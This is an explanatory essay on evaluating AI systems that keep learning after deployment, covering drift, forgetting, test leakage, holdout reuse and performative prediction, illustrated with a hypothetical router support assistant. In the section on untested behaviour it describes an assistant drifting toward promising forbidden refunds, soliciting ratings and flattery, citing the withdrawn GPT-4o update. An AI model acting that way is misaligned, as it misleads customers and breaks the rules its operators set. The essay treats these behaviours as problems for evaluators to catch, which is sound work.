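# Evaluating AI systems that keep learning after deployment

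## Systems that keep learning after release, and what there is to measure

In AI products, continual learning means learning that continues after a developer releases the system to users. For example, a music service retrains its recommender on what people played an hour ago, and a chat assistant takes notes about its user and consults them a month later. Such systems are harder to evaluate than ordinary models because a test examines the system at one moment, but the system keeps changing as people use it.

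The usual way of developing and testing AI systems relies on the model staying the same after release. A developer trains a model by adjusting the numerical weights in a neural network until its outputs on a large body of examples are good enough. The developer then freezes the weights, tests the model and deploys it to users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026), in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, notes that the freezing step is easy to overlook. Because the weights don't change afterwards, people use the same model that the developer tested. Even praising an answer from such a model does not alter its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Developers do collect feedback and release new versions, but they train each one away from users and can test it before release, so a test report remains valid until the next version.

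If a system's weights are not frozen at release, its evaluation report starts to go out of date that day. The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights whenever programmers accept or reject its suggestions. By month six, its weights differ from those it had in month one and from any that anyone tested.

### A support assistant that updates every night

Suppose a company sells home internet routers and runs a support assistant built on a language model. Customers mark each of the assistant's answers helpful or unhelpful. Every night, a job uses the day's ratings to adjust the model's weights so that answers like the well-rated ones become more likely. It also copies the best-rated answers into a file of solved cases, which the assistant searches the next day. The new version goes live at six in the morning. The company launched the assistant on 1 March,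 after it answered 70% of 500 test questions correctly.

A deployed system's *stream* is the sequence of inputs, outputs and feedback that it may learn from. For the assistant, these are the questions, answers and ratings, in order of time. A system's *state* is everything it carries over from past experience. The assistant's state consists of its weights and the case file; in other systems, the state also includes standing instructions (the prompt) or saved procedures (skills). A *snapshot* is a frozen copy of the state at one moment, which the company can test without changing it. The copy has to include the whole state from that moment, because combining the weights of 1 June with the case file of 1 March would create a system that no customer ever used.

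Engineers already save snapshots like this. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware and retrains every night. Each retraining writes an unchangeable, versioned file containing the model's parts and the historical data it consults, then switches production to the new file. The operators keep these files only for a limited time, after which nobody can use them to reproduce an old result.

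*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in the right answers to them. In April the router company brings out a new router, and customers send questions that nobody asked in March. In May it cuts the returns period from 30 days to 14, so an old question now has a different right answer. Tobin, Le and Rachakonda (2022), in *Lecture 6*, from a course on running machine learning in production, distinguish sudden drift like this from gradual drift, periodic drift such as a holiday season, and temporary drift such as a burst of malicious use. They caution that a measured shift in the data does not show how well the model performs after the shift, and that some models still perform well.

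Other changes in the stream come from the assistant itself, and can occur even if the routers and customers are the same as they were in March. Suppose customers give high ratings to answers that offer a refund. The nightly job makes such answers more common, so the next day's stream contains more conversations about refunds. Ratings for troubleshooting become rare because the assistant seldom proposes it. This is a *feedback loop*, in which the system's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

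*Plasticity* is how well a system learns new material, and *stability* is how well it keeps what it has already learned while learning other things. *Forgetting* is the loss of performance on earlier material after learning later material. A frozen model has perfect stability and no plasticity. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), on agents that learn from rewards, describes a failure of each. In catastrophic forgetting, new experience damages abilities that are still useful. In loss of plasticity, changes from earlier learning make the agent less and less able to adapt. The paper argues that stability and plasticity must be assessed together, because a method can protect old abilities simply by restricting new learning, and over time, because checks made only at the end of each task can miss forgetting that occurs and reverses between them.

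Forgetting also matters outside chatbots, and in manufacturing it costs money. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse on older ones still in production, and there is often too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Methods designed for continual learning lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to a broad set of alternatives, including plain fine-tuning (further training on the new data) and separate models for each configuration. Some of that reduction may come from better learning of the new configurations, so it does not measure the cost of forgetting alone.

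### Three levels at which a system can adapt

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort these systems by where they adapt. The lightest kind of adaptation happens within a single conversation, and every chat assistant does it. For example, after a user says she is vegetarian, the assistant suggests recipes without meat. The information is in the context, the text the model reads before each reply, and a new conversation starts without it.

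At the next level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. ChatGPT's memory is a familiar example. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version saved a fact mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember it. In 2025, a background process began compiling memories from past chats. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so a note about an upcoming July trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past trip once July is over. This makes evaluation harder because the stored memories can change while the user is away.

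At the deepest level, learning changes the model's weights. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a Yandex Music recommender that trains continuously on plays, skips and likes. A listening event takes a median of 45 minutes to reach an updated production model.

In late 2026 the first two levels are in wide use. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* reports that even free accounts have had a lighter form of memory since 2025. How widely developers update weights after release depends on the industry. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe weight modification after deployment as under research, which is fair for general-purpose assistants but understates its use elsewhere. *CS3* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, says continuous training on live data is widely adopted in its field. Language models have begun to follow in narrower products. *Improving Composer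 through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor can ship new weights as often as every five hours. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* gives a plausible reason why weight updates have lagged. Memories and revised instructions require few resources and are easy to inspect and undo, whereas a team that routinely lets a model alter its own weights needs good ways to handle privacy, poisoned data, forgetting and rollback.

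The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay limits the term "continual learning" to changes in a system's weights, which excludes changes to the store. It draws this line because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The distinction matters for repairing a system but less for testing one, since a system can change a great deal while its weights stay the same.

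In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database. The model worked through each environment's tasks in sequence. With nothing carried over between tasks, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. Putting records of its earlier attempts in its context, without changing its weights, raised the success rate to 49.4%. Adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%. The paper calls the first method in-context learning, but the records outlive each task, so the method belongs with the stores in the three-level scheme. An evaluator who checked only for weight changes would have missed the gain of more than twenty points from the records alone.

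The same result weakens one argument for external memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents with frozen weights that learn from signals such as whether a customer accepted the proposed solution, and it lists "a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update" among the drawbacks of changing weights. Using memory avoids the training run, but if it shifts behaviour this much, there seems to be little reason to skip the evaluation.

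### How many states there are to test

How often a system is updated determines how many versions there are to evaluate. Under periodic retraining, a job produces a new version on a schedule. Tobin and colleagues suggest trying this strategy first, for example with a weekly run on the last month's data. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at TikTok that rewrites search queries based on the video a user has just watched and learns from clicks and skips. Over five months, the team ran 20 weekly cycles and promoted 16 of the resulting candidates to production. This gave them 20 snapshots to test, each complete before any user encountered it. The support assistant produces 365 a year, and its company has only the hours between the end of the nightly job and six in the morning to examine each one.

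Near-continuous updating leaves no such gap. Sona delivers new weights to production every ten minutes, or 144 versions a day and more than 50,000 a year. If a thorough test takes an hour, five or six newer versions have gone out before it finishes. Some designs combine updates at different intervals. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes small local adjustments on the serving machines within the hour, a full synchronisation with the training cluster every hour, and complete retraining after days or weeks if the model needs a fundamental change. An evaluator of such a system has to say which of these kinds of update a score refers to.

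When a system adapts to each user, its state differs from one user to the next, so there is no single current state to copy and test. ChatGPT's memory serves hundreds of millions of users, and according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* it can draw on a person's past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Evaluators can sample accounts, with consent, or build up artificial ones, and either way they learn about a population of systems. ChatGPT's temporary chats can use existing memories but do not create or update any, so a tester can test one account's state without adding to it.

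### Five questions that a single score runs together

On 1 June the router company freezes the assistant's state and has staff grade its answers to 500 questions that customers sent that day. It gets 78% right. People may want that number to settle any of five questions:

1. How good is this snapshot now?
2. Has the system learned anything from its experience?
3. What has it lost?
4. Which of two learning algorithms is better?
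5. How will the system behave later?

A test of a snapshot answers only the first question, and does so properly only if the test questions resemble what customers currently ask. For this reason, O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a textbook chapter, warns that a stationary test set is not enough for a model that retrains to follow a changing environment. The answer also applies only to the 1 June version, and another version goes live the next morning.

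The assistant's rise from 70% in March to 78% in June doesn't show how much it learned, because the two tests used different questions. To measure what experience has added, evaluators need to give the same questions to a second system that lacks the experience, such as the launch version. If the launch version scores 77% on the June questions, they were mostly just easier than March's. If it scores 55% because it has no information about the new router or the new returns period, learning has added far more than eight points.

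A good average score can conceal a loss of accuracy on some questions. Say that owners of the company's oldest router send 5% of the questions, and that accuracy on their questions has fallen from 90% to 50%. This lowers the overall score by only two points, which a modest improvement on other questions can offset. To detect the loss, the company needs to think of checking this group separately and have an earlier score for its questions.

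Suppose an engineer proposes to train on corrections written by support staff instead of customer ratings. The company could run both methods for a month and compare the two snapshots, but each snapshot depends on the learning algorithm, the starting model and the particular stream it learned from. The method that learns from corrections might be behind in June and ahead by August, or its results might reflect an easier run of questions. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave every method the same tasks and repeated each comparison under five different task orders so that a lucky order would not decide the result, but a live service gets each day's stream only once.

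The test does least to answer the question about later behaviour. Perhaps 4% of the assistant's answers on 1 June promise refunds that the rules do not allow. By September the figure could be 4% or 30%, depending on future ratings and what the nightly job does with them. Grading 500 answers from a frozen copy measures neither. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study the *trajectory*, the path that a system's capabilities and behavioural tendencies take as it accumulates experience. Two companies could install the same June snapshot, serve different customers all summer, and by September have one assistant that keeps to the refund rules and another that rarely does.

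## How a fixed test set goes wrong when live data is also training data

A *fixed test set* is a set of test items that an evaluator chooses once and reuses for every version of a system. The router company already has one, the 500 questions it gave the support assistant before the March launch. It could easily run them on each new snapshot, and every score would be based on the same questions. But a score predicts how a snapshot will do with customers only if the questions resemble what customers ask now, and if neither the questions nor earlier scores on them have influenced the snapshot. A frozen model that its developer tests once, just before release, usually comes close to meeting both conditions. A system that learns from its users can violate them in several ways, some of which make the score too high and others too low.

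### The questions get old

None of the March questions are about the router that came out in April. If the assistant handles that router badly, its score on those questions can stay high while a growing share of customers get wrong answers.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how much accuracy models lose on data from after their training period. One of their datasets contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the models had to tell male from female students. Each model trained on the portraits up to some year, except for 30% held back for testing. The most accurate networks got nearly 93% right on held-back portraits from the end of the training period, but 79% on portraits from later years. A much simpler network fell from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the larger drop to details the better networks had picked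 up, which separate the sexes well within one period but lose their meaning fastest as hairstyles, clothes and image quality change.

On a second task, sorting research papers into seven subject areas, most of the models lost only about three points on a 100-point scale. How long a test set stays useful therefore depends on the task, so the router company can't rely on a figure from another company's product.

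Those models were frozen, so old test results were too favourable to them. For a system that learns, an old test set can also be too harsh. The March answer key, for example, still gives the returns period that the company shortened in May. If 20 of the 500 questions are about returns, an assistant that learns the new rule loses four points, while one that fails to learn it loses none. A widening gap between the fixed-set score and staff grades on current questions is a sign of this problem. If the fixed-set score drops in the same week as a policy change, the answer key is the first thing to check.

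Some performance measures detect ageing less well than others. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* follows a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. One measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who went home. It was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over 2018 to 2023, so it showed no decline. Over the same years, the model's average daily error in predicting beds was 7.42, against 0.04 on the training data. Some increase is normal on data a model wasn't trained on, but the AUROC did not reflect it because the model still ranked patients well even though its predicted totals were no longer accurate.

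### Test questions get into the stream

An obvious response to an ageing test set is to test on recent questions. The company did this on 1 June, when staff graded the assistant's answers to 500 questions from that day. The test was fair to the 1 June snapshot, which had not been trained on those questions. That night, however, the update job trained the assistant on the day's conversations, so from 2 June onwards the same 500 questions partly test its recall of training data.

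Staff can also leak test questions by typing them into the live assistant instead of a snapshot, which adds the questions to the training data. If they click "helpful" or "unhelpful" as they grade, they add feedback too. An assistant that writes its own notes may store a test question even if nobody rates the answer. Deleting exact copies from the training data does not fix this, because customers describe the same fault in dozens of wordings, and an answer to one often answers the rest.

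Leakage raises the score. Suppose the assistant has memorised the answers to 50 of the 500 questions, while its accuracy on the other 450 is still 78%. Its score is now 80.2%, which looks like an ordinary month's progress. The company could detect the leak by testing the assistant on new questions about the same faults. An assistant that has learned how to fix the faults should do about as well on the new questions, and one that has memorised answers will do worse.

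A repeated question isn't always a leak, because customers often ask the same things and the assistant is supposed to learn the answers. If 30% of tomorrow's customers will ask something the assistant has seen before, a test set with 30% familiar questions is representative. The score is too high when the test set has a larger share of familiar questions than the live stream of questions does.

### Choosing the best of many snapshots

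Test scores can influence a system even if no test question reaches the training data, because people use the scores to decide which version to keep.

Suppose the company tests 20 snapshots on the same 500 questions and keeps the one with the highest score, but all 20 are equally good and would each get 80% right over an unlimited supply of similar questions. On a sample of 500, a snapshot's score varies by chance with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 83.3%, which is 3.3 points too high. The company would report an improvement even though customers would still get correct answers only 80% of the time.

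The real inflation is usually smaller because successive snapshots share most of their weights and most of their case file, so they tend to fail on the same questions. If every pair of the 20 scores has a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 1.7 points. The inflation shows up as a drop in score when the winning snapshot is tested on new questions.

Reuse does more damage when engineers look at each score before deciding what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so there was nothing to learn. Half the examples were for training, and the other half, the holdout, was kept for testing. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both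 halves, then combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. No classifier can predict coin flips correctly more than 50% of the time, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had used the holdout to pick the attributes.

Their remedy is a *reusable holdout*. An algorithm called Thresholdout stands between the engineers and the test data, and handles each request for a score as follows:

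1. It computes the version's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which it varies slightly at random, it reports the training score. The engineers learn only that the training score is about right.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with some random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

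Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer it gives before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the true score, no matter how the engineers use earlier answers. They can test an enormous number of versions as long as few of them score far above their true score on the training data. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout.

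A company with 500 test questions has too few for this guarantee. For 20 versions, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings and a holdout of 10,000. The theorem also assumes that holdout items are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. It can protect a score on March questions as an estimate of performance on March questions, but not as an estimate of performance in September if the questions have drifted by then.

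*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit entries repeatedly and watch a public ranking. A team sees a new score only if its latest entry beats its previous best by some margin. Otherwise it sees its previous best score again, so it cannot build on small lucky differences. In one version, the margin depends on how often the two entries' results differ. If two snapshots of the support assistant differ in correctness on 50 of the 500 questions, the new one needs a lead of about 1.4 percentage points, or seven questions.

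The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score of the best entry so far stays close to its true score. For *k* submissions and *n* test items, the error is at most of the order of (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3). When a competition reports every score, a team that tries to exploit the ranking can produce an error of the order of √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.3 and the second by 10. The protection weakens if people hold several accounts, since *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The paper is about contestants, but several engineering teams with separate Ladders on one test set would be in the same position.

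The Ladder can help a company decide whether a candidate is a real improvement, but it can't be used to watch for decline in a system that updates every night. It displays the best score so far, so the displayed score stays the same even if tonight's snapshot is far worse than yesterday's.

Blum and Hardt found no clear sign of harm from reuse in a competition on the website Kaggle, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions to predict the quality of photographs. The public ranking used 3,600 test items, and the organisers kept another 8,400 for the final result. Overfitting to the public items should have made the leading entries do worse on the others, but they did very slightly better, by an amount that chance could explain. The top 50 entries tended to fail on the same items, which reduces the inflation, as in the calculation above. Blum and Hardt also point out that a contestant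 who uses the ranking only to check for a clear improvement over the previous best is in effect already following the Ladder.

A single competition can't show that reuse is generally harmless. Both explanations also apply to engineers who compare a few closely related snapshots and ignore small differences. They are less reassuring for a company whose script promotes the top-scoring snapshot every morning, however narrow its lead.

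### The system changes its own test data

In the failures described so far, the evaluator could in principle get an accurate score by collecting new questions and keeping them out of training. That is not enough when the system has influenced the new data too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it is about. Its example is a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

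The paper also gives a small mathematical example, which can be applied to refunds with invented numbers. Suppose that, without the assistant's influence, 70% of complaining customers with the old router and 30% of those with the new one want a refund. The assistant estimates each customer's chance of wanting a refund, and mentions refunds more readily when the estimate is higher. The true rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the estimate is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

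The assistant, trained on data from before launch, estimates 70% for owners of the old router. Acting on that estimate raises the true rate to 74%. The nightly job then updates the estimate to 74%, and acting on the new estimate raises the rate to 74.8%. With further updates, both the estimate and the rate settle at 75%.

At that point the model is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining returns the same model, and in any comparison with live data, the predicted and actual shares of these customers who want refunds are both 75%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that the data a stable model produces cannot refute its optimality. But five of every hundred customers in this group want a refund only because of the assistant. Comparing the prediction with the pre-launch rate of 70% would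 show a discrepancy, but an evaluator could easily blame it on drift.

A *performatively optimal* model is one that has the lowest error once its effect on the data is taken into account. To state the difference exactly, let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data when that model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on an item Z. The performative risk is the average error of a model on the data it produces:

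PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

The optimum minimises PR(θ), where the data distribution changes with each model considered. A stable model θ\* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from the fixed distribution D(θ\*). Retraining also holds the data distribution fixed while it compares models.

In the refund example, the optimum is an estimate of 83.3% for owners of the old router. Acting on it raises the true rate to 76.7%, so the estimate is nearly seven points too high. But the average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 at the stable point, because stronger influence makes customers more predictable. "Optimal" here means only the lowest prediction error, and a company that cares about its customers may want neither model.

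Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point near the optimum if the error function is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped and the data change only slightly when the model changes. Large neural networks generally do not meet the condition on the error function. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that a stable model can be far from optimal.

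A model's influence on outcomes can also make its predictions look wrong. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors respond, and the patient survives. The record now shows dangerous symptoms followed by survival. When the hospital retrains the model on such records, it learns to underestimate how dangerous the symptoms are.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this process in a study of 130,000 patients' records. Their model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. They divided the records into ten periods, deployed the model in each new period, altered some outcomes to reflect its influence and then retrained it. In the mildest case, doctors prevented the death after 5% of correct warnings. After one retraining, the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if the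 warnings had no effect. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors who triggered a false alarm rose from 56% to 73%. Prevented deaths do not fully explain these changes, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them.

Neither recording which patients had received an intervention nor dropping those patients from the data restored the model's lost ability to rule patients out. In other cases, the symptom may be harder to notice. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study in which repeated updates raised false alarms while the AUROC appeared stable. In that study, retraining on the full history held up better than updating on recent data alone.

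Even a model that nobody retrains can seem to get worse. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65% of its true value. The more harm the alerts prevented, the worse the model looked, so a hospital that trusted the figures might have replaced a tool that was preventing harm. Their method corrects the figures by estimating what would have happened without the alerts, but it requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect.

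A harmful model can look good for the same reason. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that predicts which patients with advanced cancer will survive six months and then gives radiotherapy only to those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor prospects, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than before. Because the model predicted their early deaths, its AUROC is as high as before or higher.

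These effects complicate updates to tools already in use. In Scotland, family doctors see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises this as a problem for the fourth version of the score, because doctors were already seeing the third. A patient may look low-risk in the new data because a doctor responded to the old score. If the new version then rates the patient as low-risk, the doctor may stop doing whatever was keeping the risk down. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that a safe update needs recent data from patients whose care was not guided by the model. In other products, an operator can get similar data by choosing a small share of the system's actions at random.

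### Behaviour that nobody thought to test

A score can also be accurate and still not measure what matters. The router company's staff check whether each answer would solve the customer's problem, but not whether it also promises a refund that the rules forbid, because nobody in March expected such promises.

A habit that nobody tests for stays roughly as common as it was at launch if the model is frozen, but it can spread if the model learns from ratings and users reward it. Suppose customers are slightly more likely to click "helpful" when an answer ends by asking them to. The nightly job makes such endings more common, and by August nearly every answer may have one while the test score stays at 78%. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, can spread in the same way.

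Staff could read all 500 test answers for anything strange. This would catch the requests for ratings but would often miss rare behaviour. If one answer in a thousand tells a customer to do something dangerous, a sample of 500 contains no such answer about 61% of the time. The first sign is then likely to be a customer complaint.

### What an unchanging test set is good for

The March questions can still show whether the assistant has got worse at March's problems. The launch version answered the same questions, so any difference in the June snapshot's score beyond chance variation comes from changes in the assistant. Holzinger and Colletti use past data this way. They test each model on the held-back items from every earlier period, splitting the data the same way for all models, to check that it still performs well on the periods it trained on.

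A fixed set also lets the company track small groups of questions across versions. If 25 of the 500 questions are about the oldest router, the company can spot ten more wrong answers in that group even when the total score barely changes.

To keep the set useful for this purpose, the company should run it only on snapshots, keep the questions and any close copies out of the training data, and use other questions to choose between candidates. It also has to handle answers that change. When the returns period changes, staff can remove the 20 returns questions and recalculate the launch version's score on the remaining 480, so that old and new versions face the same test. Larger replacements require a way to link scores on the old and new sets. Until then, the company should report the result as accuracy on questions from March, and use current questions to measure how well the assistant serves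 customers today.

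## Setting aside test data from a live stream

The router company needs test questions that match what customers ask now and that have never influenced the assistant. *Held-out data* is data from the stream that the system is never allowed to learn from. The company can hold out a share of each day's conversations, but it has to choose them before the nightly job runs, because it can't reliably undo the training afterwards.

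### Choosing what to hold out

The company could set aside single messages, conversations, customers, or business clients with many staff. Single messages are a poor choice because a customer with a faulty router may send four over two days. If two of them land in the training data, the other two test the assistant on a fault whose solution it has already seen. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat gives the example of a criminal who tries the same card ten times in a row. Those payments are not independent, so he advises treating the whole checkout session as one unit.

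Holding out larger units prevents more leaks but leaves fewer independent test cases. If the company has 40 business clients, a 5% hold-out contains two of them, and the score depends heavily on which two. The choice of unit also depends on the purpose of the test. Holding out customers shows how the assistant serves people it has never learned from. To see how a recommender on a music service handles new releases, evaluators can hold out items instead, such as every play of certain songs.

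The router company decides to hold out 5% of its customers, and to count all the staff of a business client as one customer. It assigns them like this:

1. Join the customer's permanent account number to a fixed piece of text, such as "support-holdout-1".
2. Put the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
3. Divide that number by 100 and take the remainder. A remainder from 0 to 4 puts the customer in the hold-out.
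4. Write the conversations of those customers to a separate log that the nightly job has no permission to read.

The hash produces the same result every night, so a customer never moves from the hold-out into the training data. A new random draw each night would put nearly every customer in the training data within days. The hash assigns new customers when they send their first message, so the company doesn't need to maintain a list. The fixed text should differ from the one used to assign customers to experiments, or the hold-out could fall entirely within one experimental arm. The scheme can fail when a customer opens a second account, because the new number may hash to the other group.

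No process that updates the assistant may read the separate log, including the job that copies well-rated answers into the case file. The same rule applies to people, because if an engineer reads the held-out failures and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the assistant has indirectly learned from them.

If a system receives 10,000 questions a day, holding out 5% of them supplies about 500 new test questions daily. A company can instead use test-then-train evaluation, which scores the system's answer to every question before the system trains on it, but each question can then be used for testing only once.

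### Splitting by time

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a new training method would have worked on June's conversations. She has to divide the old log into training and test data, and the date of each conversation matters as much as the customer. The table shows five conversations with two customers. On 12 June an update breaks the guest network, and on 20 June support staff find the fix.

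| Date | Conversation | Random split | Per-user time split | Global cutoff after 15 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Ana: slow wifi | train | train | train |
| 8 June | Ben: lost password | test | train | train |
| 12 June | Ana: guest network broken | test | test | train |
| 20 June | Ben: guest network broken, staff give the fix | train | train | test |
| 27 June | Ben: billing | train | test | test |

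A random split ignores dates. A per-user time split trains on each customer's earlier conversations and tests on the last one, which preserves time order within each customer's history but not across customers. Under either split, the assistant can train on the fix from 20 June and then be tested on Ana's question from 12 June, when nobody knew the fix. A global cutoff splits every customer's data at the same date, so no training data is later than the test data.

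If the engineer also needs data for choosing between candidates, she can use two cutoffs. In *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) describe training on events with time *t* ≤ *c*₁, choosing on *c*₁ < *t* ≤ *c*₂ and testing on *t* > *c*₂. They also point out that popularity counts, filters and other quantities computed from the whole log carry later information into training, even when all the training events fall before the first cutoff. Customer records can do the same. If today's record says "router replaced" and the engineer attaches it to a conversation from before the replacement, the model's input includes the outcome. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends saving the inputs as they were when the system used them.

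Leakage can change which model appears best. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027) tested seven models that predict how many more citations a physics paper will collect. It compared a random split of the papers with a split into consecutive five-year periods. Every model's error was higher under the split by period, by 38% to 151%. CasFlow had the lowest error under the random split, but its error rose from 1.058 to 2.659 and it dropped to fifth.

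Leakage probably does not account for all of that increase, because the task also changed between the two splits. Under the random split, the models were given data on each paper from its publication onward and predicted its citations over the following period. Under the other split, they predicted the next five years of citations for papers of any age that had been cited in the current five years. The new best-performing model on the citation data was Peng and colleagues' own, which also performed best under both splits on their other three datasets.

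Splits that leak are still common in recommender research. Mancino and colleagues examined 1,497 paper-dataset pairs and found random hold-outs in 35.8% of them and time-based hold-outs in 12.3%. A random split is defensible if the task is to fill gaps in a fixed table of ratings, but a deployed system has to predict what comes next. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) found that 77.3% of 75 papers on recommenders that predict a user's next choice tested on each user's last interaction.

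Gusak and colleagues measured how much the leak matters, using more than 200 model configurations and eight datasets. Their reference was a test that predicts every interaction after a global cutoff in turn. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking of configurations, the per-user split scored 0.71 against the reference. A global cutoff with one randomly chosen later interaction tested per user scored 0.91, partly because it shares the reference's test period. When they compared only the best configuration of each model, the per-user split gave an order close to the reference. The leak seems to do more harm when engineers are tuning many similar variants, as a company with nightly updates does.

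A drawback of a global cutoff is that it can leave mostly new users in the test data. In a well-known dataset of film ratings, *SplitLight* (2026) put the cutoff after 90% of the ratings and found that 82.6% of test users had no earlier history. The engineer should therefore report results for new and returning customers separately. In one of their tests, Peng and colleagues allow no user to appear on both sides of the cutoff, but they treat this as a stress test because real services keep many of their users.

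The company can use the cutoff and its hash together. The assistant's score on held-out customers from before the cutoff measures how well it handles unfamiliar people in a familiar period, and its score on held-out customers from after the cutoff also reflects the effect of time. Google recommends this kind of comparison and treats a large drop from the first score to the second as a sign that the model relies on something that goes out of date quickly.

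### Windows and gaps

A single cutoff gives only one result, and the test month may have been unusually easy. Repeating the test with later cutoffs gives a series of results. An *expanding window* always starts at the beginning of the log, so a model might train on March and be tested on April, then train on March and April and be tested on May. A *rolling window* has a fixed length and drops the oldest month each time. The window should match how the production system is trained. A model that retrains weekly on the last month's data needs a rolling window, because an expanding one would include older data that the deployed model won't train on. Śliwa and Adamczyk (2026), in *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction*, chose an expanding window for a model that rates the difficulty of monsters in a tabletop game whose designers base new monsters on all the earlier ones.

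When a system updates its existing weights, each version inherits from the last, so the test data must also be new to every earlier version. In *PinSieve*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a Pinterest model that passes some images automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. In a six-month simulation, they trained each month's candidate from the previous month's version and tested it on the following month's data. They chose the threshold for passing an image before seeing the test data. When each version passed the half of the images with the lowest risk scores, the original version missed an average of 21.7% of the low-quality images. Monthly updates on a representative random sample reduced this to 17.7%, and updates on a more carefully chosen mix reduced it to 13.3%.

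There should usually be a gap between the training and test periods, partly because a new version takes time to reach users. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025), which presents a music dataset from Yandex, uses 300 days for training, skips 30 minutes and uses one day for testing. The support assistant trains on data up to midnight and goes live at six, so a faithful test skips those six hours and runs until six the next morning.

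Labels that arrive late require a longer gap. A cardholder may take two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment, and until then the payment looks legitimate. Manapat's example model, trained at the end of December, uses payments only up to the end of October. The 60-day wait makes the labels more complete, but the newest test data are two months old when the model goes live.

### Feedback exists only for what the system did

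Suppose the assistant also decides warranty claims. The company finds out whether a router was faulty only if the assistant accepts the claim, because the customer then sends the router back for a technician to inspect. Holding out some customers for testing does not solve this, because the assistant rejects claims from them too.

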